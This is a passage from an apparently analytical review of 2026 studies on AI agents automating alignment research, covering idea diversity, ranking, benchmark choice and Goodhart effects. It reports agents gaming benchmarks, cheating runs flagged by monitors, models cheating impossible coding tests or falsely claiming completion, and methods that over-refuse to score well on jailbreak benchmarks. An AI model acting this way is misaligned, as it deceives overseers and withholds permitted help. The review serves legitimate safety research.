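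The newer model might also have made a difference, if Claude Opus 4.8 is better at recognizing and abandoning weak ideas. Neither study ran both models on the same problem. The April result could also be partly due to chance, since it is based on two teams.

### What people had decided before the August runs began

Both groups of August teams started with many of the same human decisions. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures because researchers had studied them widely and deployed models could plausibly show them. They also chose the benchmarks that defined success and banned agents from copying behavior from stronger models. For each benchmark, the briefing included a line on what would improve the score, such as advice to answer using only what a passage states. Comparing the two groups can't show the effect of these decisions, because both groups shared them.

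The budget also favored some directions over others. Only 2 of the 1,601 methods proposed in Chen and colleagues' study relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good outcomes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limit of half an hour on one chip. In the April study, Wen and colleagues report that directions based on reinforcement learning mostly failed because the models were too small, and that they might work on more capable models. In both studies, a practical choice made before the agents began work largely ruled out a research direction.

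Human researchers also influence the agents through the literature. In the sycophancy experiments, 98% of the proposals follow a technique from a 2023 paper, so a direction that people took three years earlier shaped nearly everything the agents did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help, because agents on both sides had read the same human work. They measured how much one more idea adds to a field that people have already explored, and found that it adds roughly nothing. That result is consistent with early choices no longer mattering, but it is equally consistent with earlier choices shaping the field so strongly that a new suggestion couldn't change anything.

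The null result also covers only problems like these, where the agents had several benchmarks for each failure and a good score usually meant a better model. On a fuzzy task, where nothing like a leaderboard shows an agent that its starting idea is poor, the agent might keep that idea much longer.

### Other teams of agents

No outside group appears to have repeated either comparison. Several 2026 papers on AI research agents are relevant to how copies spread out, but none varies the direction that people supply.

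*AutoScientists* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that AI copies try similar ideas before they have seen each other's work. It describes a system of cooperating agents that tried to train a small language model more efficiently. In one test, the developers gave six agents the same starting code and cut off all communication among them. Within their first two experiments, five of them found the same first improvement, which was to halve the amount of data the model processes in each training step. About a third of the team's budget went to such duplicates, which a shared record of earlier attempts would have prevented.

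After that, the agents that made further progress took different paths and ended up with versions that couldn't be combined. The copies were therefore most similar at the first step, perhaps because the best first step was obvious. This complicates the simple assumption that every pair of ideas is equally correlated. It also shows that sharing results narrows the search by letting agents copy the leader, but broadens it by telling them what others have already tried.

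Early steps can also hold back a single agent. According to *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), independent runs of the same research agent often get stuck in regions the paper calls "idea basins", at quite different scores, and more compute doesn't free them. The paper's remedy is to split the agent into several branches at intervals. Each branch keeps the files and code so far but starts with an empty conversation, and after a fixed period the agent continues from the branch with the best score. Across thirteen research and engineering tasks, this beat a single continuous run with the same amount of compute.

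This suggests that part of an agent's tendency to stick with its early direction comes from its conversation history, which is easy to erase. Chen and colleagues' setup did something similar by starting each attempt with a fresh session, a file of notes and the leaderboard. That might be another reason the human ideas faded so quickly in August, though nobody has tested it.

*AIM* (2026) proposes choosing the directions before writing any code. It counts the distinct research directions a search has covered and points out that no procedure with N experiments can cover more directions than one that starts with N distinct ideas. This is true by definition, and it assumes that one experiment is a fair test of a direction. The paper also argues that breadth matters most when there are many possible directions and few of them are nearly as good as the best. That fits the April study, where many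 methods did fairly well and the best one was far ahead.

This approach had two problems in April's development runs. The ideas that Claude wrote in advance were too similar, and the agents stuck with them for too long. *SwarmResearch* (2026) avoids the second problem by design. One agent coordinates many others and can tell them which ideas have been explored or ask them to be more or less adventurous, but its instructions forbid it to tell them which idea to pursue.

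## Tests of whether AI agents can judge which directions to pursue

The agents in the April and August experiments had a score to follow, so they could find out within hours that a starting idea was poor. Many alignment problems have no such score, and a company that can't run everything has to choose directions before it has results. If agents choose well, their choices can replace the ones people made early on; otherwise the early human choices still matter. Six studies from 2026 tested parts of this ability, mostly on general machine learning problems. They cover which ideas agents come up with, how well agents rank those ideas, and when agents give up on one.

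### Proposing what researchers went on to do

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents write research proposals based on the literature available at the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. They compared the proposals with the 11,566 papers that people published in those areas between January and August 2026.

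Six language models each wrote 300 proposals per area under four conditions. In one, the agents knew only the area. In the others, they got an assigned topic, a map of popular tasks and methods, or an assigned topic plus access to one another's proposals. Including later tests with larger groups, the agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals.

To compare ideas, a language model reduced each paper or proposal to five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model then compared each human paper with the five most similar proposals and counted a part as matched if it matched in any of those proposals. Rarer matches count for more, because each part has the weight −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. Among machine learning systems papers, 28% share a problem with another paper and only 4% share an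 approach, so the weights are about 1.8 and 4.6.

Researchers rarely duplicate one another, so Zhong and colleagues ran the same calculation on the human papers alone and used the result as the human level. On average, the agents reached 18% of that level for ideas and 26% for citations (the overlap between reference lists). No group of agents reached half the human level on either measure.

The gap is widest for the concrete parts of an idea. For agents with assigned topics, this table gives the share of the 5,188 human papers in machine learning systems that had a match.

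| Part of the idea | Other human papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

One example concerns models made of many specialized parts, of which only a few run at a time. Loading a part that isn't in memory is slow. The human researchers retrained the component that picks the parts, so that it would favor recently used ones. One AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged, try to predict which parts a prompt would need, and load them early.

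The agents in the table wrote only 300 proposals, which explains part of the gap. But when Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, 3.8 to 17 times more, the match with human ideas rose slowly and leveled off well below the human level. One would expect this if a single model's proposals are strongly correlated.

Agents did better on broad directions. Zhong and colleagues compared human papers on automated research with an equal number of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents. The human papers covered 200 distinct tasks. Agents that knew only the area covered 36, agents with assigned topics covered 125, and those that could also read one another's proposals covered 192. This last group also used most of the methods that people used, but it reached only about half of the human combinations of task and method, weighted by how common they were.

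So the agents covered the field's tasks mainly because Zhong and colleagues had assigned them topics, in proportion to how often each topic appeared in past papers and with extra weight for recent years. With this method, new work follows old work, as in the Pólya urn, and a topic that nobody had written about would never be assigned.

### Whether agreement with people is the right standard

Similarity to human research is a doubtful measure of a proposal's quality. An agent that chose X-ray crystallography along with Kitcher's chemists would score well because everyone else had chosen it too. The wash-out claim depends on copies pursuing directions that people passed over, and this measure counts every such proposal as a miss. The agents were also at a disadvantage because the 2026 papers could respond to events that year that the agents didn't know about.

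The study's results add to the doubt, because agreement with human ideas and rated quality went in opposite directions for two of its models. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas, but human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, but its proposals received 46.9, close to the 49.5 that the human papers received.

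Zhong and colleagues tested whether the unmatched proposals, those with no human counterpart, were good ideas that people had overlooked. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. Their average rating for likelihood of success was 46.6 for unmatched proposals, 54.2 for matched ones, and about 71 for the human papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker ideas.

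That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. There were only 48 proposals in each group, and their overall ratings hardly differed (37.9 and 39.2). The reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, so the blinding was not very effective. The human papers described completed work, which makes an idea look feasible. Nobody carried out the AI proposals, so the ratings are predictions.

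### Ranking ideas before the results come in

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, ran the experiments that agents proposed, including the ones the agents ranked last. Each agent started from one of seven language-processing papers, all so recent that little follow-up work existed, and got no suggested direction. It proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold it had set in advance, and ranked them from most to least worth pursuing. The study tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each working both alone and as a team of several instances. Other AI agents then implemented the 415 experiments, each limited to 45 minutes on one chip, and three models audited the results.

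The auditing models, two of which also searched for earlier work, rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Most of these were modest extensions. About 44% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written from the paper alone, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one of the seven papers, all eight runs of the four larger models began with the same experiment.

The agents were much less useful at ranking their ideas. In 38% of cases, their first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment an agent had written down first did almost as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first, and their rankings roughly followed that order.

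The agents' forecasts of which experiments would pass had a similar weakness. Their Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better) was 0.192, and always forecasting the average pass rate would have scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model that read only the paper and the five proposals forecast about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. That extra work apparently did little to improve the agent's forecasts.

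The test has no human baseline, so human researchers might rank such experiments no better than the agents did. Models supplied every label, and two of the three auditors were also models under test. Every experiment was run regardless of its ranking, and an agent might reason more carefully if its ranking determined which experiments were run.

Kanke also found that an agent's ranking agreed more with rankings by models from the same company than with rankings by other companies' models, so a panel of copies of one agent would add little to that agent's own judgment. Kanke cites a test by Baig, Joren and Benton in which models judged AI safety research proposals and agreed with experts little better than chance.

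### Choosing what to run when there is a score

Agents do better when a fixed score decides what is good. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added a selection step to an agent that writes and improves machine learning programs. The agent keeps a tree of the programs it has tried, with their scores, and extends the tree in four steps:

1. It picks the program with the best score so far as the parent.
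2. It writes 15 changed versions of the parent, without running them.
3. The preference model compares the versions in pairs, in a knockout tournament, using the programs and scores already in the tree.
4. The agent runs only the winner, scores it and adds it to the tree.

The preference model is Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with no training for this purpose. It also writes the versions it judges. One variant reads only the plans and code, while the other also runs pilot experiments for up to five minutes before deciding.

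Foster and colleagues tested both on 20 tasks, with ten runs per task and 24 hours on one chip per run. A score of 0 is the worst result any agent produced on a task, and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark came out.

| How the agent chose among the 15 versions | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reading plans and code | 0.711 |
| By reading and running pilots | 0.729 |
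| By running all 15 and taking the best validation score | 0.748 |

The last row is a ceiling, because the extra runs didn't count toward the 24 hours. Reading closed about 40% of the gap between random choice and that ceiling, and pilots closed about 70%. Both variants needed roughly 15 hours to reach the score that random choice reached in 24. However, a run with a preference model had only about a 59% chance of beating a run without one on a randomly chosen task, and the confidence intervals only just exclude 50%.

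Foster and colleagues also measured how often a model could pick the better of two programs from earlier runs. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right 65% to 67% of the time without running any experiments. Five minutes of pilot experiments raised accuracy to 78.5%, and four hours raised it to 84%. This supports the wash-out claim wherever short pilots are informative, because agents can test an unfamiliar method without anyone having to predict its worth.

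But the 15 versions all descend from the same parent, so the preference model chooses among variations on one approach. The agent decides which approach to extend when it picks the parent, and it still picks whichever program scores best. Foster and colleagues leave that step to future work.

### Giving up on a direction too early

First results in open-ended research are often discouraging, and someone has to decide whether the idea or the test was at fault. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models take on, and the other was about finding a way to detect that a table of data differs from the data a model learned from. For each question,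 the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments. An author of the original paper then graded the result.

Both authors rejected the agent's paper, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did nearly all the engineering unaided, and both authors found the initial ideas similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested those ideas on small datasets, many of them artificial or chosen by hand, and treated a weak result as final. Because they tried the most ambitious idea first, this left them with the least interesting one.

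The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on the first of three methods after five hours, when it saw some positive results. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. With about 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. This is like a halving procedure that tests each option once, with a noisy result, and so tends to drop options that need careful testing. Kirgis and colleagues had seen the same haste in trial runs and had told the agents to explore for longer, but this did not work.

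Feedback didn't help much either. The agents ran an AI reviewer on their own drafts, and it never accepted one in about fifteen rounds. It found many of the faults that the human graders later found. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The agents responded to the criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and each left more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

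Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. One grader, David Africa, had separately argued that judgment about directions would be the last part of research to be automated. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. As a check, they reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. That agent spent its $3,000 in about two days, mostly moving from one hypothesis to another, and also produced nothing novel.

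A rule against switching directions may help. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own directions. The agents run on models from three companies and start with different research styles, so their directions differ partly by design. Each agent must submit a proposal to a supervising agent, which is not allowed to suggest directions, and then pursue that proposal for at least 60 of the run's 300 time steps. Every 50 steps, each agent must also review its own work as an outside researcher would.

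Du and Chung gave agents the research questions from three published papers, withheld the findings, and counted how many findings the agents rediscovered. Station recovered 62.7% on average, compared with 15.4% for OpenAI's multi-agent system and between 14.4% and 20.6% for an earlier system called AI Scientist-v2. On one of the papers, about whether game-playing agents form plans, they also ran Station without the supervisor or the self-reviews. The share of findings it recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project shrank from 67 to 55.5 steps.

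Holding agents to a direction probably accounts for some of that difference, but Du and Chung removed both mechanisms at once, so the supervisor's share is unknown. Even the reduced version did far better than the other systems, which recovered between 6% and 19% on that paper, so most of Station's lead has some other cause. Chung also co-authored the paper. It appeared in 2025, so the models may have been trained on it, though the other systems ran on the same or similar models and recovered little.

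Agents can persist with a direction that isn't worth pursuing. An author of the game-playing paper rated 24 proposals in which Station's agents went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5. The main complaint was that the proposals focused on minor details.

### One researcher's taste in a file

If agents lack taste, a company could try to write down a person's. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, for a research loop that improves how a simulated four-legged robot navigates among obstacles. They stored one researcher's preferences and reasons as a network of linked statements, which the agents consulted at four points, including when choosing the next experiment. They then ran the same loop without the network. Both versions worked on eleven lines of research and recorded each prediction before the experiment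 ran.

The stored taste didn't raise the score, a success rate out of 100 weighted toward crowded rooms. The best navigation program that came out of training scored 91.0 without the stored taste and 88.5 with it. The version with stored taste reached 92.4 by adding a collision filter to a finished program, but it chose the filter's setting from five candidates using the same test that produced the score. Each version disproved about three quarters of its hypotheses.

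The researcher's profile changed where the agents looked. It named four areas to search, one of which was adjusting a program after training. The version with the profile ran five experiments of that kind, while the version without it ran none in 34 experiments. The version with the profile also carried lessons from one line of research to another. Without the profile, seven lines of research separately discovered the same flaw in the example data before one of them fixed it, and that fix produced the score of 91.0.

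In the lying example, a file of the four people's preferences might lead the copies in 2028 to quite different methods that score about the same. Whether the early choice still matters would then depend on what the score leaves out. But a different researcher operated each version of the robot study, on separate computers, so some of the difference in direction may come from the operators. The shared set-up also contained much of the researcher's taste, such as the extra weight on crowded rooms, so the comparison is a weak test of having no human direction.

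### What the tests imply, and which need repeating

When results can be scored, agents already choose well enough to save experiments, so a company could reasonably let them overrule an early human choice of method. On open-ended questions, none of these tests shows agents choosing directions as well as experienced people do. This is a reason to keep people involved in those choices, but it doesn't mean that particular early choices must last. Much of the help that people gave the agents was general, such as a list of topics or a rule to stay for 60 steps, and neither requires knowing in advance which direction is best. If such help can make up for most of what agents lack in judgment, a company could use them to undo a narrow early choice, but nobody has tested this directly.

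Some of the results may already be out of date, since a stronger model might choose better, or write such good candidates that choosing matters less. Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and their finding about premature commitment matters most to the selection claim. Station ran on models of about the same age. Zhong and colleagues used several of the smaller models in their families, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, though newer models did not match human ideas better than older ones. Foster and colleagues used a single 27-billion-parameter model in their full runs.

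The other two would benefit more from a better comparison than from a newer model. Kanke tested models from September and October 2026 and found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. Stronger models may therefore propose better directions before they learn to rank them. Kanke's study needs a group of human researchers to rank the same experiments, and the robot study needs one person to run both versions.

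A fair repeat of the work of Kirgis and colleagues needs new, unpublished questions and authors willing to spend days grading the results. The personas paper is now public, so an agent could look up the answer or remember it from training.

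## Evidence on how the choice of evaluation steers automated research

Agents choose among methods fairly well when they have a score to follow, so the score may be the early choice that lasts. In the lying example, the copies could drop the detector within a day if retraining scored higher on the leaderboard. But if the test set gives credit only to detectors, retraining can't score higher, however many copies try it. A direction that the test set gives no credit for looks the same as one that doesn't work to an agent told to raise its score. The copies may therefore search widely among the methods that can raise the score and not at all among the others.

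This has already happened to some extent with weak-to-strong supervision. Anthropic's April study used performance gap recovered, a measure from a 2023 paper. Bowkis and colleagues mention it as one that people devised and agents now optimize. The agents in the study could invent any method but couldn't change the measure.

### What an imperfect score does to a long list of ideas

Suppose every idea has a true quality, such as how much it would reduce lying in a future model, and also a score on the company's test. Express both in standard deviations from the average idea, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. If r is 1, the score ranks the ideas perfectly, and if r is 0, the company might as well draw lots. Ideas that score s have an average true quality of r × s. If a team scores N independent ideas and adopts the top one, then

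expected true quality of the winner = r × expected best of N

where the expected best of N is the average of the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution.

| Ideas scored | Expected best of N | r = 0.9 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1.49 | 1.34 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.94 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 2.92 | 1.46 |

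Picking the top-scoring idea from nine with an accurate score (r = 0.9) gives a better result than picking from a thousand with an inaccurate one (r = 0.3), 1.34 against 0.97. With the inaccurate score, the team would need roughly 140,000 ideas to match the result from nine. Tripling r triples the quality of the chosen idea, while going from nine ideas to a thousand only about doubles it.

The leaderboard would give the opposite impression. If the score is just true quality plus independent noise, the winner of the thousand appears to be 10.8 standard deviations of quality better than the average idea, though it is really 0.97 better. The winner of the nine appears to be 1.65 better and is really 1.34 better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula. Leaving out errors that all candidates share, and in the notation used here, *The Winner's Curse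 in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) has the winner's score overstating its gain by

(1 − r²) × spread of the scores × expected best of N

so the exaggeration grows with both the noise and the number of candidates. Noise can also make a harmful change look helpful. If a change makes a system worse by some amount, and the noise in the score is typically of the same size, the change gets a positive score about 16% of the time. In those cases, the score is too high by about one and a half times that amount.

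If the errors are random, a team can raise r by repeating its tests. With r = 0.3, testing 100 ideas ten times each takes as many runs as testing 1,000 ideas once, but it raises r to about 0.7 and the winner's expected quality from 0.97 to 1.77. If r is low because the test measures the wrong thing, repeating it doesn't help.

### When a higher score means a worse method

The table depends on three assumptions. The ideas must be independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. The score must track quality as well among the best ideas as among ordinary ones. The errors must follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare.

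*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a simple model in which the score equals true quality plus noise. In this model, searching harder for high scores never hurts, because raising the score always raises quality, though by less than the score suggests. But in the paper's experiments with language models, quality did not always rise with the score, so the simple model must be wrong in some way.

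Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen. One is the loss in the table, which the paper compares to drafting basketball players on height alone. Another is that a score that worked for ordinary candidates abruptly stops working for exceptional ones. This second failure is harder to anticipate because it appears only when the search is large.

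Selecting ideas by score is much riskier when extreme errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) compares normal errors with heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values much more often. With heavy tails, the score can become negatively correlated with quality among the top scorers. By the paper's rule of thumb, even if score and quality have a correlation of 0.9, a team may do worse if it selects more strictly than the top 49%, so taking the best of nine ideas would already be too selective. To pick the top 1% safely, the team would need a correlation of 0.99995. Nobody seems to have measured whether the errors in alignment benchmarks have heavy tails, but a bug that gives a useless method a perfect score could be one source of them.

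### Climbing one benchmark or several

In their August study, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when agents optimize a narrow measure. Agents in the main experiments had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, but in a side experiment, one team had to improve on only one. That team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in the text it is processing. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on its target benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. The negative figure means the model did worse on that benchmark than with no training.

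Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team scored on a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods. Half of each team's agents achieved at least 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the possible improvement on their respective benchmarks. These gains barely carried over to the benchmarks a team hadn't seen, where its winning method changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. More attempts would probably not have made the gains carry over, because the teams were already raising the scores on their own benchmarks.

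A single jailbreak benchmark also rewards a model for refusing too much, because a model that refuses every request never complies with a harmful one. The researchers added a gate that rejects methods if the model stops answering harmless questions. On two of the benchmarks, the methods that failed the gate closed more headroom than those that passed, 80.1% against 28.6% on one and 95.2% against 43.1% on the other. One method left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests, when the gate required 58%. Without the gate, the agents would have had reason to pursue such methods. The human decision to include it therefore shaped the search more than any of the starting ideas people supplied.

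Broader measures did better. When the agents had several benchmarks to raise, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a benchmark that no agent had seen, though that is a low bar. For two of the failures, the researchers also ran Petri, the automated audit, on methods from different ranks of the leaderboard. A mid-ranked method showed nearly all of the audit improvement that the top method did. The score was useful for separating poor methods from decent ones but much less useful for separating decent methods from the best, so the later part of a long search may raise the score without improving behavior much.

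The measure doesn't have to be a public benchmark. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, and Petri audits of all ten failures provided the score. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The 65% is probably a little high because it is the best of many attempts on the same audit. It also covers only the ten failures the researchers chose to audit.

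An automated monitor also flagged 2.4% of the 1,601 methods in the August study as cheating, and none became a reported result. The true rate may be higher, because monitors miss some cases. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models the transcripts of 169 research runs that contained cheating and asked them to identify the commands responsible. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on F1, which combines how many of the commands it found with how often it was right. Finding the exact commands is harder than deciding whether a run contains cheating, so the 2.4% may be closer to the true rate than this result suggests.

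### Failures that nobody has a test for

Some alignment failures have no benchmark, either because they have only just appeared in the most capable models or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Agents then have no score to improve. The August study lists this as a way that automated alignment could fail, and it is the clearest case of agents not searching at all outside what people score. Ten failures each received hundreds of agent-hours because researchers had already built tests for them, and a more dangerous failure without a test would have received none.

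Chen and colleagues suggest filling the gap by training a model to forecast which failures the next generation will show, using earlier generations as practice. They also suggest a system that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Somebody would still need to trust the forecast in the first case and notice the failure in the second.

Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so a half-hour training run and a quick benchmark would miss them. The researchers expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability in such cases, because feedback on capability is easier to get. An agent that follows the score would favor working on failures that show up quickly, even if others matter more.

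### Carrying a method to new data

The April study shows a milder version of the same dependence. The agents refined their methods against the chat data only, because they had found ways to score well on the math and coding data without doing the intended task. Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods the agents had found on chat to math and coding, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method worked on both. The other worked on math but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's unaided judgments, which were much weaker there.

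Wen and colleagues also tried the method that estimates how likely each label is to be correct, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data. On Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they didn't draw out the model's judgments well enough, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. The method may still work at scale, but the result shows that a high score on small models and one dataset is weak evidence of how well a method will work on the model a company wants to release.

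### A score that the agents can't touch

Hambardzumyan and colleagues provide the best evidence that a better evaluation makes extra compute more useful. Their agents entered 30 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models, and the score was the agent's percentile rank among the human entries. In earlier systems, each agent decided how to check its own work and reported its own score. Performance rose for a while and then fell as the search went on. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) changed the procedure:

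1. They split the data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final program.
2. A separate program scored each submission on the search data, and the agents saw only the score, never the correct answers.
3. After the search, the system picked the final program by its score on the last 10%, which had played no part until then.

They compared this with agents that evaluated themselves, using the same language model and eight chips in both cases.

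| | Percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents' own evaluation | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Two more days of compute added about four points with the fixed evaluation and none without it. That gain is only slightly larger than the standard error of each average, but the gap between the rows with and without the fixed evaluation is far larger.

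Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the evaluation fixed and outside the agents' control. Choosing the final program on separate data instead of the search data made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier agents had been misled by noise, such as a lucky split of the data, and sometimes by bugs, rather than having memorized their data. At least one bug gave a perfect score to any program and ruined the rest of the search, which is the kind of rare, huge error that the normal model leaves out.

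Where people agree on what counts as success, this evidence supports the claim that abundant AI labor makes early human agenda choices matter less. Kaggle competitions come with an agreed measure, so the researchers only had to make the agents' feedback match it. They also warn that agents with more compute may begin to overfit even a fixed test.

### Errors that reviewers don't notice

Much of alignment research has no final test to match. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next generation is safe to deploy. The plan's product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. They assume that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it. The plan could still go wrong, in their view, through the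 following steps:

1. Nobody can safely put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal.
2. Human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed. If people train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will be the ones that reviewers don't notice.
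3. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same errors, so their papers will agree with one another even when they are wrong.
4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here, an optimistic mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone discovers it.

Their example for the third step is ten papers that all support the conclusion that an AI is safe but depend on the same unproven theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose a company initially thinks the AI is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is safe. If the ten papers are independent, the chance that the AI is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If the papers are either all right or all wrong, together they provide only as much evidence as one paper, and the chance is still 33%.

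They also say that people can't reliably supervise how a body of research is steered, including how much effort each direction gets. On this view, reviewers couldn't easily tell whether copies had chosen good directions, even after seeing the results.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite the companies' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of cases. The testers knew the tasks were impossible, so these figures show that agents misreport their work, not that reviewers miss the misreports. The claim that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones is a prediction, which Bowkis and colleagues propose testing on tasks that experts can judge but ordinary reviewers can't.

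Chen and colleagues reply that it is safer to automate research on failures that can be measured well. They originally wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. A later version refers instead to pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, which is more accurate because fallible people choose the benchmarks, and the single-benchmark teams showed how much depends on that choice. Their argument is a good reason to start with sycophancy or jailbreaks, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a future AI will behave well in a situation that no benchmark covers.

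Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would eventually make fuzzy tasks gradable. For example, people may be able to judge a safety argument only roughly. If a training method could reliably use those rough judgments to train a strong model to give its own best judgment, the model's verdict could serve as a score for other agents to improve.

It is hard to know whether the method worked. Performance gap recovered compares the strong model with one trained on correct labels, which nobody has for a truly fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about any training on easier substitute tasks, since measuring how well the skill transfers requires some way to evaluate the real task. They are also doubtful about dividing a fuzzy question into smaller ones for people to check, because some of the smaller questions would still be fuzzy and existing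 methods for combining the answers don't handle correlated errors.

### Whether agents could write the tests themselves

If agents could build and revise good evaluations, people's early choices would matter much less. Two studies from October 2026 tested parts of this ability, but on general AI benchmarks rather than on alignment.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EvalResearchBench*, asked AI agents to build a cheap test that would rank 13 AI models the way 14 established benchmarks do. Each agent had to write at least 100 questions and the programs to grade them, with three hours, $100 for its own running costs and $100 for trial runs. It could see only four models' results on six of the benchmarks. Nine agents made one attempt each, and one built a test so expensive that the money ran out before the test had covered all the models.

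The best test, by Grok 4.7, put about 75% of the pairs of models in the same order as the established benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%, and 91% is the most that any test could achieve, because the benchmarks disagree with one another. For comparison, the researchers chose sixteen public sources of questions and drew 120 questions from them at random, which ordered about 68% of the pairs correctly. Of the eight agents' tests that covered all the models, only four, including Grok's, beat that sample at ordering pairs. In the joint normal model, one can convert a share p of correctly ordered pairs into a correlation:

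r = sin(π × (p − 0.5))

This gives about 0.70 for the best test and 0.54 for the random sample. The agents also made avoidable mistakes. In one part of Grok's test, six of twenty questions carried almost all the weight, and equal weights would have matched the benchmarks' scores better. Claude Fable 5.1's test best matched the scores on the visible benchmarks, but another test was a better match for the hidden ones.

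People had supplied the 14 benchmarks, so these agents didn't have to decide what was worth measuring. Li and colleagues come closer to testing that decision. They asked an agent running on Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, to create a benchmark for AI research agents and revise it ten times. After each revision, two models attempted the tasks. The agent's goal was to make the benchmark hard, so lower scores were better. A panel of AI judges rejected invalid versions, since the agent could otherwise make its tasks hard by making them impossible.

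The agent built one benchmark with no human direction. For another, about whether a scientist's reply to a reviewer really answers the criticism, people gave the agent either a one-sentence description or a detailed specification with a list of sources.

| Direction from people | Score of Muse Spark 1.1 | Score of Nemotron, which took no part in the revisions | Score of Claude Opus 5, which took no part either |
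| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
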